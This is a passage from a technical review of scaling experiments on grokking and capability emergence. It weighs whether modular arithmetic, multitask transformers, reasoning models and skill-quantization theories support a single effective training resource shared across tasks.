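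Bi and colleagues decline to claim that the operations share the same exponents, which would place them in one universality class. The exponent estimates varied between operations, but they also varied with the estimation method, and small moduli distort them. Even including the largest modulus tried for addition, 397, the moduli span less than a factor of ten, which is too narrow a range to separate the true exponents from these distortions.

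They also could not establish whether the transition is continuous or first-order. Universality applies to continuous transitions, in which the two states merge at the critical point. In a first-order transition, such as boiling at ordinary pressure, the two states remain distinct and can coexist. In the finer runs, U fell below zero for the two largest moduli, which suggests a first-order transition. But the values of m across seeds formed a single group, whereas coexistence should produce two.

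### How different the operations are

Agreement between operations is weaker evidence for a shared law than it appears, because some of them are almost the same task. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except 0:

3^0 = 1, 3^1 = 3, 3^2 = 2, 3^3 = 6, 3^4 = 4, 3^5 = 5

Modulo 7, 2 equals 3^2 and 6 equals 3^3, so their product is 3^(2+3) = 3^5 = 5. Apart from the entries for 0, the multiplication table modulo 7 is therefore the addition table modulo 6 with different labels. Multiplication modulo any prime p corresponds to addition modulo p − 1 in the same way, and division corresponds to subtraction. If a network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, the difference in labels doesn't matter, so the two operations are nearly the same task to learn.

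Kataria's two tasks, addition and division, are not equivalent in this way, because swapping the two numbers changes the answer to a division but not to an addition. The separate fits gave data exponents of −1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division. Doubling the data therefore cuts the time 3.9-fold for addition and 4.3-fold for division, a difference within the error expected when each fit uses half the runs. The similar exponents are the most direct support for claim 2 in these experiments, but they cover only the trade-off between data and steps for two closely related operations.

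*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) compared the four arithmetic operations modulo 97 in 280 runs, using two sizes of transformer and seven values of weight decay. Only 49% of the subtraction runs generalised, compared with 70–73% for each of the other operations. This is surprising because division modulo 97 is subtraction modulo 96 with new labels and a few extra entries for zero. The division table might be easier to learn because 96 has many divisors, while 97 is prime. A forecaster who had measured only one of these two tasks would have misjudged the other, even though their rules are nearly identical.

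### Fractions or numbers of examples

Bi and colleagues found no significant trend in the critical fraction as the modulus grew. If the fraction is constant, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the size of the table, which is the square of the modulus.

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, derived a different rule for networks with one hidden layer. Tian models each hidden unit as climbing a landscape during training, where height measures how well the unit's output matches the correct answers. With the full modular addition table, every peak corresponds to a wave of a single frequency, and a network can combine these waves to solve the whole task. With too few examples, the peaks can correspond to memorised entries instead. Tian proved that a random sample of about M log M examples, up to a constant factor, is enough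 to preserve the useful peaks for addition modulo M.

Since the table has M² entries, the required fraction falls as (log M)/M. Tian's experiments, averaged over 20 seeds, followed this trend. Bi and colleagues' main experiment used moduli from 53 to 251. Over that range, the required fraction should fall by a factor of about 3.4, but their crossings stayed within a few hundredths of 0.39.

Differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. Bi and colleagues trained transformers with a weight decay of 1.0 and looked at internal activity, while Tian trained simpler networks with a weight decay of 0.0002 and looked at accuracy. Kataria's runs used moduli of 97 and 113, which are too close together to show which rule is right. Raising the modulus from about 100 to about 1,000 would require 100 times as many examples under a constant fraction, but only about 15 times as many under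 Tian's rule.

Tian's experiments also show a limit of Kataria's formula, in which a higher learning rate always shortens training. When data is scarce, raising the learning rate can prevent a network from finding a general solution. With a modulus of 127 and only 20% of the table to train on, Tian's networks found a general solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised at 0.005.

### The shape of the transition

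Chen and colleagues tested whether the transition keeps its shape as the modulus changes. For networks learning addition modulo 97, they calculated ν = 1.44, where ν is the exponent that sets how quickly a transition narrows. To check this value, they used seven moduli and recorded when each run first reached 50% accuracy on unseen entries. The spread of these times across runs, relative to their mean, shrank as the modulus grew, at a rate that gave ν = 1.40. At that value, doubling the modulus reduces the relative spread by about 39%.

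They then tried a data collapse with 350 runs. They plotted accuracy against training time for each modulus, centred each curve on that modulus's average transition time, and stretched the time axis by the modulus to the power 1/ν. The curves agreed best at ν = 1.50. The same method applied to the spread of transition times gave a best value of 1.39.

The rescaling uses one exponent for all seven moduli, so it is a stricter test than shifting and stretching each curve freely. The collapse supports a common curve shape for addition with different moduli. But centring each curve on its own transition removes the information about when the transition happens, so the collapse would look just as good if the thresholds followed no rule. Chen and colleagues also used only one task, one network size and one data fraction, so they did not measure how much of one resource can replace another.

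### The weight norm as an internal variable

The settings in Kataria's formula might combine into one number because they all act through one property of the network, possibly its weight norm. This is the square root of the sum of the network's squared weights, which are its parameters apart from a few constants. The weight norm rises while the network memorises, and then weight decay reduces it.

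Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, measured the weight norm at which MLPs learning modular addition began to generalise. With a modulus of 59, this critical norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 for every data fraction from 0.30 to 0.65. In another set of runs, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the time of generalisation sevenfold but the norm by less than 1%. But the critical norm depended on weight decay, falling from 63 to 49 as weight decay rose from 0.3 to 3. It also grew with the modulus, from 42 at modulus 29 to 67 at modulus 97.

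The near-constant norm looks like a threshold, but it could be a by-product of training. To find out, Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple, ρ, of its critical value. The networks generalised at every norm tested in this experiment, though after different delays.

| Norm relative to its critical value (ρ) | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|
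| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Over most of this range, the time grows as e^(αρ), with α about 7.5, so holding the norm 15% above its critical value roughly triples the delay. With a limit of 20,000 steps, the networks at ρ = 1.30 would all have seemed unable to learn the task. Similarly, many networks with a weight decay below about 1.0 did generalise, and the others may only have needed more steps, although Kataria suggests that such networks settle permanently into memorisation.

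The same α fitted four moduli between 41 and 71, explaining 99.6% of the variation. That figure overstates the support for the law, because the fit used five constants (one α and a separate offset for each modulus) to match twelve median times. α also differed between designs, and was about 15 for a small attention model, the type of network on which transformers are based. Adding layer normalisation, a standard transformer component that rescales internal activity, largely removed the total norm's control over timing.

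The weight norm therefore affects how fast a network learns, but reaching a particular value does not by itself make the network generalise. The norm is also a result of training, so a forecaster can't set it in advance like the amount of data or the number of training steps. Predicting it from those quantities would require the same kind of formula that an effective resource is supposed to provide.

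### Where more of a resource stops helping

An effective resource must increase with every input that improves performance, and increasing it must never make performance worse. Verma's results from experiments with transformers learning addition modulo 97 violate these requirements in several ways.

Almost no network generalised at very low weight decay. From 210 runs, Verma put the threshold, where half the networks generalise, at a weight decay of 0.0158. Above it, the training time fitted

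T ∝ (λ − 0.0158)^−0.757

Far above the threshold, Verma's formula behaves like a power of the weight decay λ, with an exponent not far from Kataria's 0.64. Close to the threshold, training time rises faster as weight decay falls than it would under a plain power law with the same exponent. Cutting weight decay from 0.1 to 0.02 lengthens training about tenfold under Verma's formula, but only 3.4-fold under the power law. A weight decay of 10 made all the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which inputs to combine, behave identically.

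Larger models could also do worse. At a weight decay of 1.0, transformers with 0.82 million parameters generalised reliably, while those with 85 million collapsed until their heads were identical. More training sometimes undid generalisation, as it did in four of the 20 small networks that Verma trained for 20,000 passes through the data. A developer would normally adjust weight decay and learning rate for a larger model, which might prevent the collapse. An effective resource for real models may therefore have to assume well-chosen settings for each size, as scaling laws for language models usually do.

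The threshold also depended on the type of network. It was 0.0511 for an MLP and 0.0365 for an LSTM, an older design that reads its input in sequence. For Mamba, a newer sequential design, it was 0.0144, close to the transformer's value. Verma compared the three transformer sizes at only three values of weight decay, and considers this too few for a data collapse. These runs therefore show where success and failure occur, but they don't test whether size and weight decay combine into one variable.

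### Which claims arithmetic supports

Claim 1, that each task has its own effective resource, holds approximately for MLPs in the middle of the range Kataria tested. There, a product of powers explains most of the variation in log time to generalise. The version with interactions, whose exponents change with the training settings, typically predicted the time for unseen runs to within a factor of about 1.5. The simple product fails at the edges of the range, where data is scarce or weight decay is very low or very high. A better formula for R would need limits on data and weight decay as well as exponents.

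Claim 2, that tasks share one R, has passed only one test, a comparison of the data exponents for addition and division. Kataria did not report separate exponents for width, learning rate and weight decay on each task, which are needed to fill in even a two-row sensitivity table and check whether its rows are proportional. The existing 297 runs would be enough for a first attempt at estimating them, although the width exponents would be very uncertain because the runs cover only three widths.

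The evidence for Claim 3 comes only from addition, where Chen and colleagues found the same curve shape at seven moduli. Testing the claim across tasks would mean fixing ν and the curve's shape from addition, then predicting how quickly the transition narrows for an operation that is not a relabelled version of addition. Multiplication of permutations is a candidate because the order of the factors matters, so no relabelling can turn it into modular addition.

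## Whether other small tasks follow the same law

Addition and division modulo a prime gave similar data exponents, but they are closely related tasks. Claim 2 requires one resource to replace another at the same rate across tasks that have little in common, such as sorting a list, following a grammar and recognising an image. Most experiments on such tasks varied only one resource, so they show how thresholds move but not how much of one resource replaces another.

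### Eight tasks at six model sizes

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting lists, comparing two numbers, finding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, addition, multiplication, and finding the remainder of a division. Each task had three levels of difficulty, and every batch of 64 examples was a new random mixture of the 24 combinations. Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three consecutive checkpoints.

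The amount of data was always 64 times the number of steps, so the experiment varied only the number of parameters, N, and the number of steps, T. If all tasks share R = N^a T^b, the number of steps needed to reach any task's threshold is proportional to N^(−a/b). On a chart of log steps against log parameters, the tasks should then form straight lines with the same slope but different heights. The hardest levels of two tasks do not fit this pattern.

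| Parameters | Steps to learn remainders | Steps to learn three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 16,000 | 7,500 |
| 1.8 million | 9,100 | 10,500 |
| 7.4 million | 8,100 | 6,900 |
| 25.2 million | 6,200 | 11,500 |
| 85 million | 6,000 | 7,900 |
| 151 million | 5,800 | 13,000 |

Larger networks learned remainders sooner, but size had no consistent effect on addition. Billa did not fit exponents, but straight-line fits to the logarithms of the published figures give these slopes for the three tasks that took the networks longest.

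| Task | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| Addition | −0.14 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Multiplication | −0.22 | −0.12 | −0.07 |

A slope of −0.16 means that ten times as many parameters cut the number of steps by about 31%, and a slope of +0.05 means that they increase it by about 12%. The standard errors for these two slopes are 0.03 and 0.05, so the difference between hard remainders and hard addition looks too large to be chance. The slopes for addition and multiplication also get weaker as the numbers get longer. If that pattern is real, the effect of model size on training time changes even within one operation.

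The standard errors understate the noise in these figures. Billa trained every size with three random seeds and reports that learning times for hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but does not state whether the published figures are averages or single runs. In a separate experiment with the same settings, the smallest network took 19,500 steps to learn three-digit addition instead of 7,500. Using that value in the fit changes the slope from +0.05 to −0.07, with a standard error of 0.07, and the difference from remainders is no longer clear.

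The same rerun removes the most direct evidence against claim 2. According to the table, after 10,000 steps the smallest network had learned hard addition but not hard remainders, while the largest had learned remainders but not addition. No single R could produce this rank reversal. In the rerun, the smallest network had learned neither task by step 10,000, so the largest was ahead. The other reversals in the table either compare networks with different learning rates or depend on gaps no larger than the usual spread between seeds.

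Billa used a learning rate a third as high for the three largest networks and planned their training to last twice as long. These changes make the slopes unreliable measurements of the effect of size, but they should not make the slopes differ between tasks. Under a shared R, a change in learning rate multiplies the steps for every task by the same factor, which shifts every slope by the same amount. If tasks respond differently to the learning rate, claim 2 is already wrong for that setting.

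The two tasks may also have needed different kinds of learning. The hardest remainder problems involve dividing a number of up to ten times p by p, where p is 13, 17, 19 or 23, so there are only 724 different questions. By the time it learned the task, the largest network had trained on each question about 21 times and the smallest about 59 times, so it is plausible that they memorised the answers. Three-digit addition has about 800,000 questions, and each network had trained on only a few percent of them. A larger network may need fewer repetitions to memorise answers but be no faster at finding a rule, although Billa did not test this.

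### A signal inside the network

If tasks shared a scaling variable, their transitions might involve a similar change inside the network. Billa tracked a measure called RankMe, which is roughly the number of dimensions a network's internal activity occupies during a task. Activity spread evenly over five directions gives a RankMe of 5. For every task and network size, RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 training steps and then recovered. For remainders, it fell to about 2 at every network size. The networks needed further training after the fall before they learned the harder tasks.

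This is weak evidence that the collapse predicts a capability. The collapse happens early in training for every task, so it will come before any capability that takes thousands of steps to appear. Its depth distinguished hard tasks from easy ones in 93% of pairs, but among tasks of similar difficulty it predicted which came first no better than chance. Billa also measured the collapse in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, on puzzles that require putting objects in order. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reached 50% accuracy by the end of training. The 410-million-parameter model went through nearly the same collapse, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and later fell to 4%.

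### The effect of training on other tasks

Billa's networks learned all their tasks together, and the other tasks in the training data can change how large a network must be to learn a given one. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) studied this with ListOps, a set of nested formulas. One example is the maximum of 3 and (the minimum of 7, 4 and 9), which is 4. The formulas used maximum, minimum, median and a sum taken modulo 10 or 26. The networks had to write out each intermediate result, and the test formulas contained triplets of numbers that never occurred in training.

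Networks of many sizes were trained on each of the 15 possible combinations of maximum, minimum, median and sum, to find the parameter count at which accuracy passed 50%. With modulo 26, combinations that included the median needed about twice as many parameters as maximum or minimum alone. Adding sums raised the requirement by a further factor of about 1.5. But sums alone needed the most parameters, at least twice as many as any mixture that contained them. Among the mixtures with sums, those with more operations needed fewer parameters.

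The same task therefore had different size thresholds, depending on what else the network was learning. To find out why, Both and colleagues examined the networks' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input symbol. Networks trained on mixtures arranged the symbols in numerical order and separated odd from even. Networks trained only on sums showed no visible pattern. As a check, the researchers shuffled the results in the modulo 10 addition table so that it could only be memorised. Learning the shuffled table was almost as hard as learning the real one on its own, which suggests that the sums-only networks were memorising too.

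They then took a three-layer network with a width of 48, which had failed to learn sums when trained only on sums. They trained it on maximum and median, then gradually replaced those problems with sums over 1,000 steps, and it immediately began to learn sums. By the usual estimate of 12 × layers × width², this network has about 83,000 parameters. A three-layer network with a width of 96, which they describe as slightly above the threshold for learning sums alone, has about four times as many.

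Claim 2 allows thresholds to differ between tasks, so a forecaster could treat "sums after maximum and median" as a separate task from "sums alone". That saves the claim but makes it less useful, because a real training set contains thousands of kinds of problem and every mixture would need its own thresholds. Including the mixture in R is no easier, because R would need a number for how much practice at one task helps with another, and that number depends on the pair of tasks. The network in the transfer experiment also began to forget maximum and median, which are easier, once those problems were gone from training, while it was still improving at the hardest operation. The fixed order of abilities that claim 2 predicts can therefore hold only while the training mixture stays the same.

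### The order of skills within a task

A task such as addition contains several smaller tasks, one for each digit of the answer. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters to add four whole numbers below 1,000, and tracked each digit separately. The network learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, whereas people start with the units because they need the carry from each column for the next one.

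The statistics of the problems may explain this. If one of the four numbers is 902, the total is more likely to reach 2,000, so an input's leading digit helps predict the answer's leading digit. An input's units digit alone doesn't help predict the answer's units digit, because the other three numbers make every final digit equally likely. The network can partly predict the lower digits only once it has some information about the carries into higher columns.

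Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Even after hundreds of thousands of steps, the network's error rate on most of the other digits was almost as high as random guessing would give. In another run, they left the answers correct but gave the network no training signal for the thousands digit. The error rate on the other three digits stayed near 90%, as expected from random guessing among ten digits.

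A fixed learning order is compatible with claim 2, but this result shows a dependence that R does not include. More training steps on the units digit did not help when the network could not learn the thousands digit. Defining tasks as whole answers would avoid this problem only if the parts of different tasks depended on one another in similar ways, and Zhao and colleagues found that they do not. A network learned to multiply a long number by a single digit from both ends of the answer towards the middle, but when sorting numbers it learned to compare their lengths first and then all the digit positions at about the same time.

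More training also temporarily made a network worse at comparing four-digit numbers that differed only in the thousands digit. The network first learned to name the larger number, but got worse at around step 200 because it was learning to answer "equal" when digits matched, and three of the four did. It later recovered. An R that always rises with training steps cannot reproduce that dip.

The answer format also affected the shape of the curves, which is relevant to claim 3. On the same problems, when the network had to write the sum backwards, units first, it still learned the highest digits first, but more slowly and with sharper transitions.

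### Reasoning models and longer problems

Larger models can be tested on similar tasks at far greater length. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and write out their working before they answer. The tasks were adding n numbers, checking whether n brackets were properly nested, deciding whether a string of n bits had an even or odd number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list of n. Each model attempted 100 problems at each of 12 lengths, from 2 to 500.

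They described the chance of a correct answer with the formula

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the chance for very short problems, p∞ is the chance that remains for very long ones, and ν sets how quickly performance falls between them. A model with twice the ν performs equally well on problems twice as long. For addition, ν rose from 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. Laber and colleagues then fitted ν ∝ N^β twice for each task, once with the same p∞ for all five models and once with a separate p∞ for each model.

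| Task | β with a common p∞ | β with separate p∞ | Version that predicted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.85) | 0.58 (0.39 to 0.77) | Common |
| Finding an item | 0.52 (0.19 to 0.86) | 0.42 (0.06 to 0.78) | Common |
| Odd or even | 0.69 (0.40 to 0.98) | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.57) | Separate |
| Brackets | 0.69 (0.31 to 1.06) | 0.07 (−0.17 to 0.30) | Separate |

The table shows 95% credible intervals in brackets, for the temperature setting that DeepSeek recommends. With a common p∞, the four tasks appear to share an exponent. With the version that predicted held-out results better for each task, the exponent β ranges from 0.07 to 0.69, and the intervals for the addition and bracket tasks do not overlap.

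The brackets task shows how assuming a common p∞ made the tasks look alike, as in a false data collapse. The task has two possible answers, so a large model that loses track of a long problem still guesses right about half the time. Small models often failed to give any answer and scored close to zero. A formula with a common p∞ cannot represent this difference directly, so the fitted value of ν absorbs some of it, which makes the benefit of size look larger.

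β is not an exponent ratio, since the experiment has only one resource, N. It describes how the size threshold grows with the length of the problem, because a model needs N proportional to n^(1/β) to handle length n. Doubling the length takes about 2.7 times the parameters for addition, 3.8 times for finding an item and 16 times for odd or even. Claim 2 permits such differences. They do mean that a forecaster who has measured how the threshold moves for longer sums cannot assume that it moves the same way for longer strings of bits. The exponents also rest on only five models, and the largest comes from a different base model, Llama, while the other four come from Qwen, so size is not the only difference between them. Laber and colleagues note this limitation.

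### An artificial language

The exponents of 0.5 and 1.5 that Lubana and colleagues found in their artificial language also describe how thresholds move as a problem grows, but the thresholds for several other abilities in the same experiment did not move.

The network learned the language in stages. It produced grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects could go together, and after about 10,000 steps, it learned which descriptions suited which entities. Its performance on two narrower tasks, unscrambling sentences and writing a sentence that contains given words, improved soon after these changes.

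When Lubana and colleagues increased the number of descriptive properties, neither grammar nor the matching of subjects, verbs and objects took longer to learn, so the exponent for both is 0. In the unscrambling task, the transition stayed at the same point for sentences that use only grammar and the matching rule, but came later for sentences that describe an entity. A single task can therefore contain parts with different scaling laws, and its average score would follow neither law.

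The staged learning is the most encouraging result here for a shared scaling variable, because several tasks improved together when the network learned something they all required. A forecaster who tracked grammar could have anticipated the first gains in unscrambling. But this only identifies groups of tasks that share a threshold. It doesn't provide a common rate for converting training resources into capability. The scaling exponents don't provide one either, because the number of properties is a feature of the problem rather than a resource that a developer puts into training.

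### From random walks to natural language

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, varied parameters and data separately across a series of increasingly language-like problems. The simplest was a random walk on a graph, in which a walker moves between points along randomly chosen links and the network has to predict the next point. The second used artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before it, with frequencies taken from real web pages. The last three used text generated by a one-layer transformer, text generated by a two-layer transformer, and the web pages themselves.

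They measured the exponents with which the loss fell as N grew with D fixed, and as D grew with N fixed. These correspond to α and β in the loss law. When the size penalty and the data penalty are equal, the local exponent ratio b/a is β/α. The last column of the table gives β/α, calculated from their average exponents for two-layer transformers.

| Training sequences | Size exponent (α) | Data exponent (β) | β/α |
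|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 8,000 points | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Each token depends on the last | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Web pages | 0.35 | 0.51 | 1.44 |

From the second row down, the size exponent falls steadily as the text becomes more like language, while the data exponent stays near 0.5. Where the size and data penalties are equal, doubling the data has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by about 1.5 in the second row and 2.7 in the last. If this factor differs so much between kinds of text, a researcher could not measure it on the simplest text and apply it to language.

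Part of the change comes from how the networks were set up, not from the text. The networks in the last row used the standard rules for setting initial weights and learning rates, while those in the rows above used maximal update parameterisation, a set of rules designed to keep learning consistent as a network gets wider. With the latter rules, the size exponent for web pages was about 0.5, the same as for text from a two-layer transformer. That leaves the comparison between the second row and the two below it, where the ratio rises from 0.56 to 0.85 and 0.93. But the exponents within each row vary by roughly 10 to 20% between fits, so even this difference is only suggestive.

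The exponents also changed within one kind of problem. For a random walk on 1,000 points rather than 8,000, the size exponent was 0.67 and the data exponent 0.68, so their ratio was about 1 instead of 0.73. Barkeshli and colleagues found similar instability in language when they refitted the Chinchilla data with a separate curve for each model size. The data exponent mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.6, and the average squared error was about a sixth of that from the single loss law. A better fit is expected because separate curves have many more constants, but a formula with one fixed pair of exponents may still be only a rough description of even one task.

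These exponents describe loss on a whole dataset, not the threshold at which a capability appears. Each network was also trained on only one kind of sequence. Tasks within one language model share training text, and they might share an exchange rate even though separately trained networks do not.

### Images

The evidence from images concerns a different quantity, the number of values that training can adjust, called d. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, studied networks in which d is small and a fixed random map converts the d values into changes to all the network's parameters. Training can then reach only a small random subset of the possible networks. When d is too small, this subset contains no good network, and as d grows, training shifts sharply from failure to success. The paper reports such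 transitions in both image and language models.

The full network exists whatever the value of d, so d is not a quantity like N, and the critical d is not the number of parameters a task needs. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the location of the transition also depended on the training protocol, so a difference in the critical d between two image tasks could reflect the tasks or the protocol.

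Their theory gives another reason why the critical d might not transfer between tasks. Near a good network, the loss rises steeply when some combinations of parameters change and hardly at all when others do. Suppose the loss is ½ × 100 × x² along a steep direction and ½ × 0.01 × y² along a flat one. A starting point one unit away along the steep direction has a loss of 50, while one unit away along the flat direction the loss is 0.005. If the target is a loss below 0.01, the second starting point already meets it. Two tasks can therefore have the same pattern of steep and flat directions, and starting points equally far from a solution, yet need different values of d. Cheng and colleagues derived a formula that accounts for the direction of the starting point. In controlled tests where direction mattered, it predicted the transition much better than formulas that ignored direction.

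Image generation is a closer parallel to the language experiments. Lubana and colleagues cite work by Okawa and colleagues on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. According to that work, a network cannot perform a combined skill until it has learned the component skills, and then it improves suddenly. The units digit depends on the thousands digit in a similar way, but the diffusion work is about what causes a sudden gain, not the rate at which data replaces parameters.

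### The experiments compared

Only two of the experiments below varied parameters separately from training time or data, the minimum needed to measure an exchange rate. The only data collapse among them used problem size as its scaling variable.

| Tasks | Resources or settings varied | Data collapse tested | Exponents shared between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders, addition, multiplication | N and T, with D tied to T | No | Unclear: slopes run from −0.22 to +0.05, but one rerun removes the clearest difference |
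| Nested maximum, minimum, median and sum | N and the mixture of tasks | No | Not measured: the size threshold for sums at least halves in a mixture |
| Separate digits of a sum | T, with some digits randomised or untrained | No | Not measured: lower digits depend on higher ones |
| Long sums, brackets, odd or even, finding an item | N | No | No, for growth with problem length: addition and brackets differ |
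| Grammar, descriptions and unscrambling in an artificial language | T, with D tied to T | Yes, against the number of properties | No, for growth with problem size: 0, 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Random walks, simplified text and web pages | N and D | No | Probably not: β/α runs from 0.56 to 1.44, partly because of training rules |

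## Why simple tasks make a single axis likely

Several theories predict that one number can describe what a network has learned, whichever resource limits it. They assume that networks learn separate skills in a fixed order, so any network that has learned ten skills has learned the same ten, and the number 10 fully describes its abilities. Arithmetic comes close to meeting these assumptions, but language and perception often don't.

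### Skills in order of frequency

The simplest of these theories is the quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, describe it, the model assumes that knowledge comes in discrete chunks, called quanta, and that a network has either learned a given chunk or not. Some skills come up far more often than others. If k is a skill's rank, with the most common skill at k = 1, its frequency is

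p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Here α sets how quickly the skill frequencies fall and is unrelated to the α in the loss law. With α = 0.9 and infinitely many skills, 57% of examples need the most common skill, 15% need the second most common and 0.7% need the tenth.

Each skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a network needs k times as many parameters for k skills as for one. A network learns a skill only from examples that require it, so the training time for the k-th skill is proportional to 1/p_k, or k^(α+1).

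In the model, loss can fall smoothly even when abilities appear abruptly, because the loss depends on the share of examples that need skills the network lacks. With α = 0.9, that share is 7.7% after the network learns ten skills and 4.2% after it learns twenty, so each additional skill in that range lowers it by only about 0.35 percentage points on average.

### Multitask sparse parity

A string of bits has odd parity if it contains an odd number of ones, and even parity otherwise. In sparse parity, only a few positions count. If these are the first, third and fourth, the string 10110 has three ones there, so the answer is odd. Changing the second or fifth bit makes no difference. Knowing only two of the three relevant bits gives no information about the answer.

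In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) used 32-bit strings with three relevant positions. The network had to find these positions among 4,960 possible triples. In the multitask version, each skill has its own triple, and extra input bits indicate which skill applies. The skills' frequencies follow the power law above.

To obtain exact results, Nam and colleagues replaced the network with a sum of terms a_k b_k g_k. The function g_k gives the right answer for skill k and zero for every other skill. Training adjusts only the numbers a_k and b_k, which play the part of two layers of a network. The strength of a skill, s_k, is their product as a fraction of its target value, and it grows as

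s_k(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/s_k(0) − 1) e^(−c p_k T))

where T is training time and c is a constant that includes the learning rate. Each of the two numbers grows at a rate proportional to the other. While both are small, almost nothing happens, and then they speed each other up, which produces a sudden rise. Because time enters only through p_k T, a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to reach any given strength. On a logarithmic time axis, all the skills have the same curve, as claim 3 requires.

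A real network has to discover g_k. Nam and colleagues accounted for this with one constant for each resource, measured on networks learning a single skill. Discovering g_k slowed learning by a factor of 22, and a skill required about 800 examples and four hidden units. The k-th skill therefore needs 800/p_k training examples in total, proportional to k^(α+1), and a network with 4k hidden units. With α = 0.9, the requirements relative to the first skill are as follows.

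| Skill | Training time or data | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 21 | 5 |
| 10 | 79 | 10 |

The tenth skill takes about 79 (10^1.9) times as long to learn as the first but needs only ten times as many parameters, because the parameter count of a network with one hidden layer is proportional to its width.

Nam and colleagues tested these rules on a small network learning five skills, with α = 0.6. Under the rule for data, the first skill should appear at about 1,350 examples and the fifth at about 17,700. Using constants from the single-skill networks, they predicted roughly when all five skills would appear as time, data or width increased. A transformer trained with α = 0.9 also followed the k^1.9 rule for time, but the test covered only five skills, so the figure of 79 for the tenth is an extrapolation. The results for width were the noisiest because networks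 occasionally used hidden units for a rare skill before a more common one.

### The effective frontier

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, turned this picture into a general theory. They rank patterns in the data by frequency and define the frontier, k*, as the rank that separates the patterns a network has learned from the rarer ones it hasn't. Each resource sets its own limit on k*:

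- With N parameters, the limit is proportional to N^γ, where γ is at most 1 and measures how efficiently the network uses its parameters.
- With D examples, it is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), because a pattern has to appear in the data before a network can learn it.
- With T training steps, which measure compute when the network's size is fixed, it is proportional to T^(1/(β(α+1))). The exponent β sets how strongly a pattern's frequency affects the speed of learning, and β = 1 gives the quantization model's rule.

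The lowest limit determines k*. Suppose a network has enough parameters for 50 patterns, enough data for 20 and enough steps for 30. Its k* is 20, and doubling the parameters does not change it. With α = 0.9, doubling the data raises k* to 29, but more data can then raise it only to 30, the limit set by the number of steps.

This makes k* a bottleneck axis rather than a product of powers, because adding parameters can't make up for patterns missing from the data. The theory therefore has no exponent ratio in the usual sense. The closest equivalent is how fast parameters and data must grow relative to each other. With α = 0.9 and γ = 1, doubling k* takes twice the parameters and 3.7 times the data.

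Zou and colleagues tested the separate limits on networks that learned to copy 1,000 symbols of varying frequency. When data was scarce, the loss fell with exponents within 0.03 of the predicted values for five different frequency distributions. The results were less neat for network size, where the frontier grew as N^0.53 (N is the number of hidden units). At that rate, a network would need about 77 times as many units to learn the tenth pattern as to learn the first. All of these runs stopped at 10,000 steps, so training time may have limited the larger networks.

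Zou and colleagues varied one resource in each series of runs and kept the others plentiful, so they did not test the rule that the lowest limit determines performance. That rule matters most when two resources are about equally scarce, which is the balance developers aim for in training. Zou and colleagues expect the larger of the size and data penalties to dominate eventually, but the two are nearly equal for Chinchilla, so counting only the larger one would leave out almost half of the combined penalty.

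### Premises behind the single axis

The argument for one axis relies on five premises:

1. Each task needs one skill.
2. The order of learning is the same whichever resource is scarce.
3. Skills neither help nor hinder one another.
4. Test questions resemble the training data.
5. The learning algorithm stays the same.

Modular addition meets the first premise because one rule fills the whole table and the answer is a single symbol. Translating a contract needs many skills, but this alone does not rule out a single axis. If the translation needs skills 10, 40 and 200, a network can do it once k* reaches 200. The exam questions in MMLU presumably draw on skills from throughout the list, so the average score would rise gradually as k* passed them. Claim 2 could still hold, but a forecaster could no longer infer the curve's shape from a task that needs only one skill.

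Claim 2 depends more on the fixed order. In the parity experiments, every skill needs the same number of hidden units and examples, so frequency alone determines the order in which skills are learned, whichever resource is scaled. A network that learns only modular addition has a single skill, so there is no order that could change.

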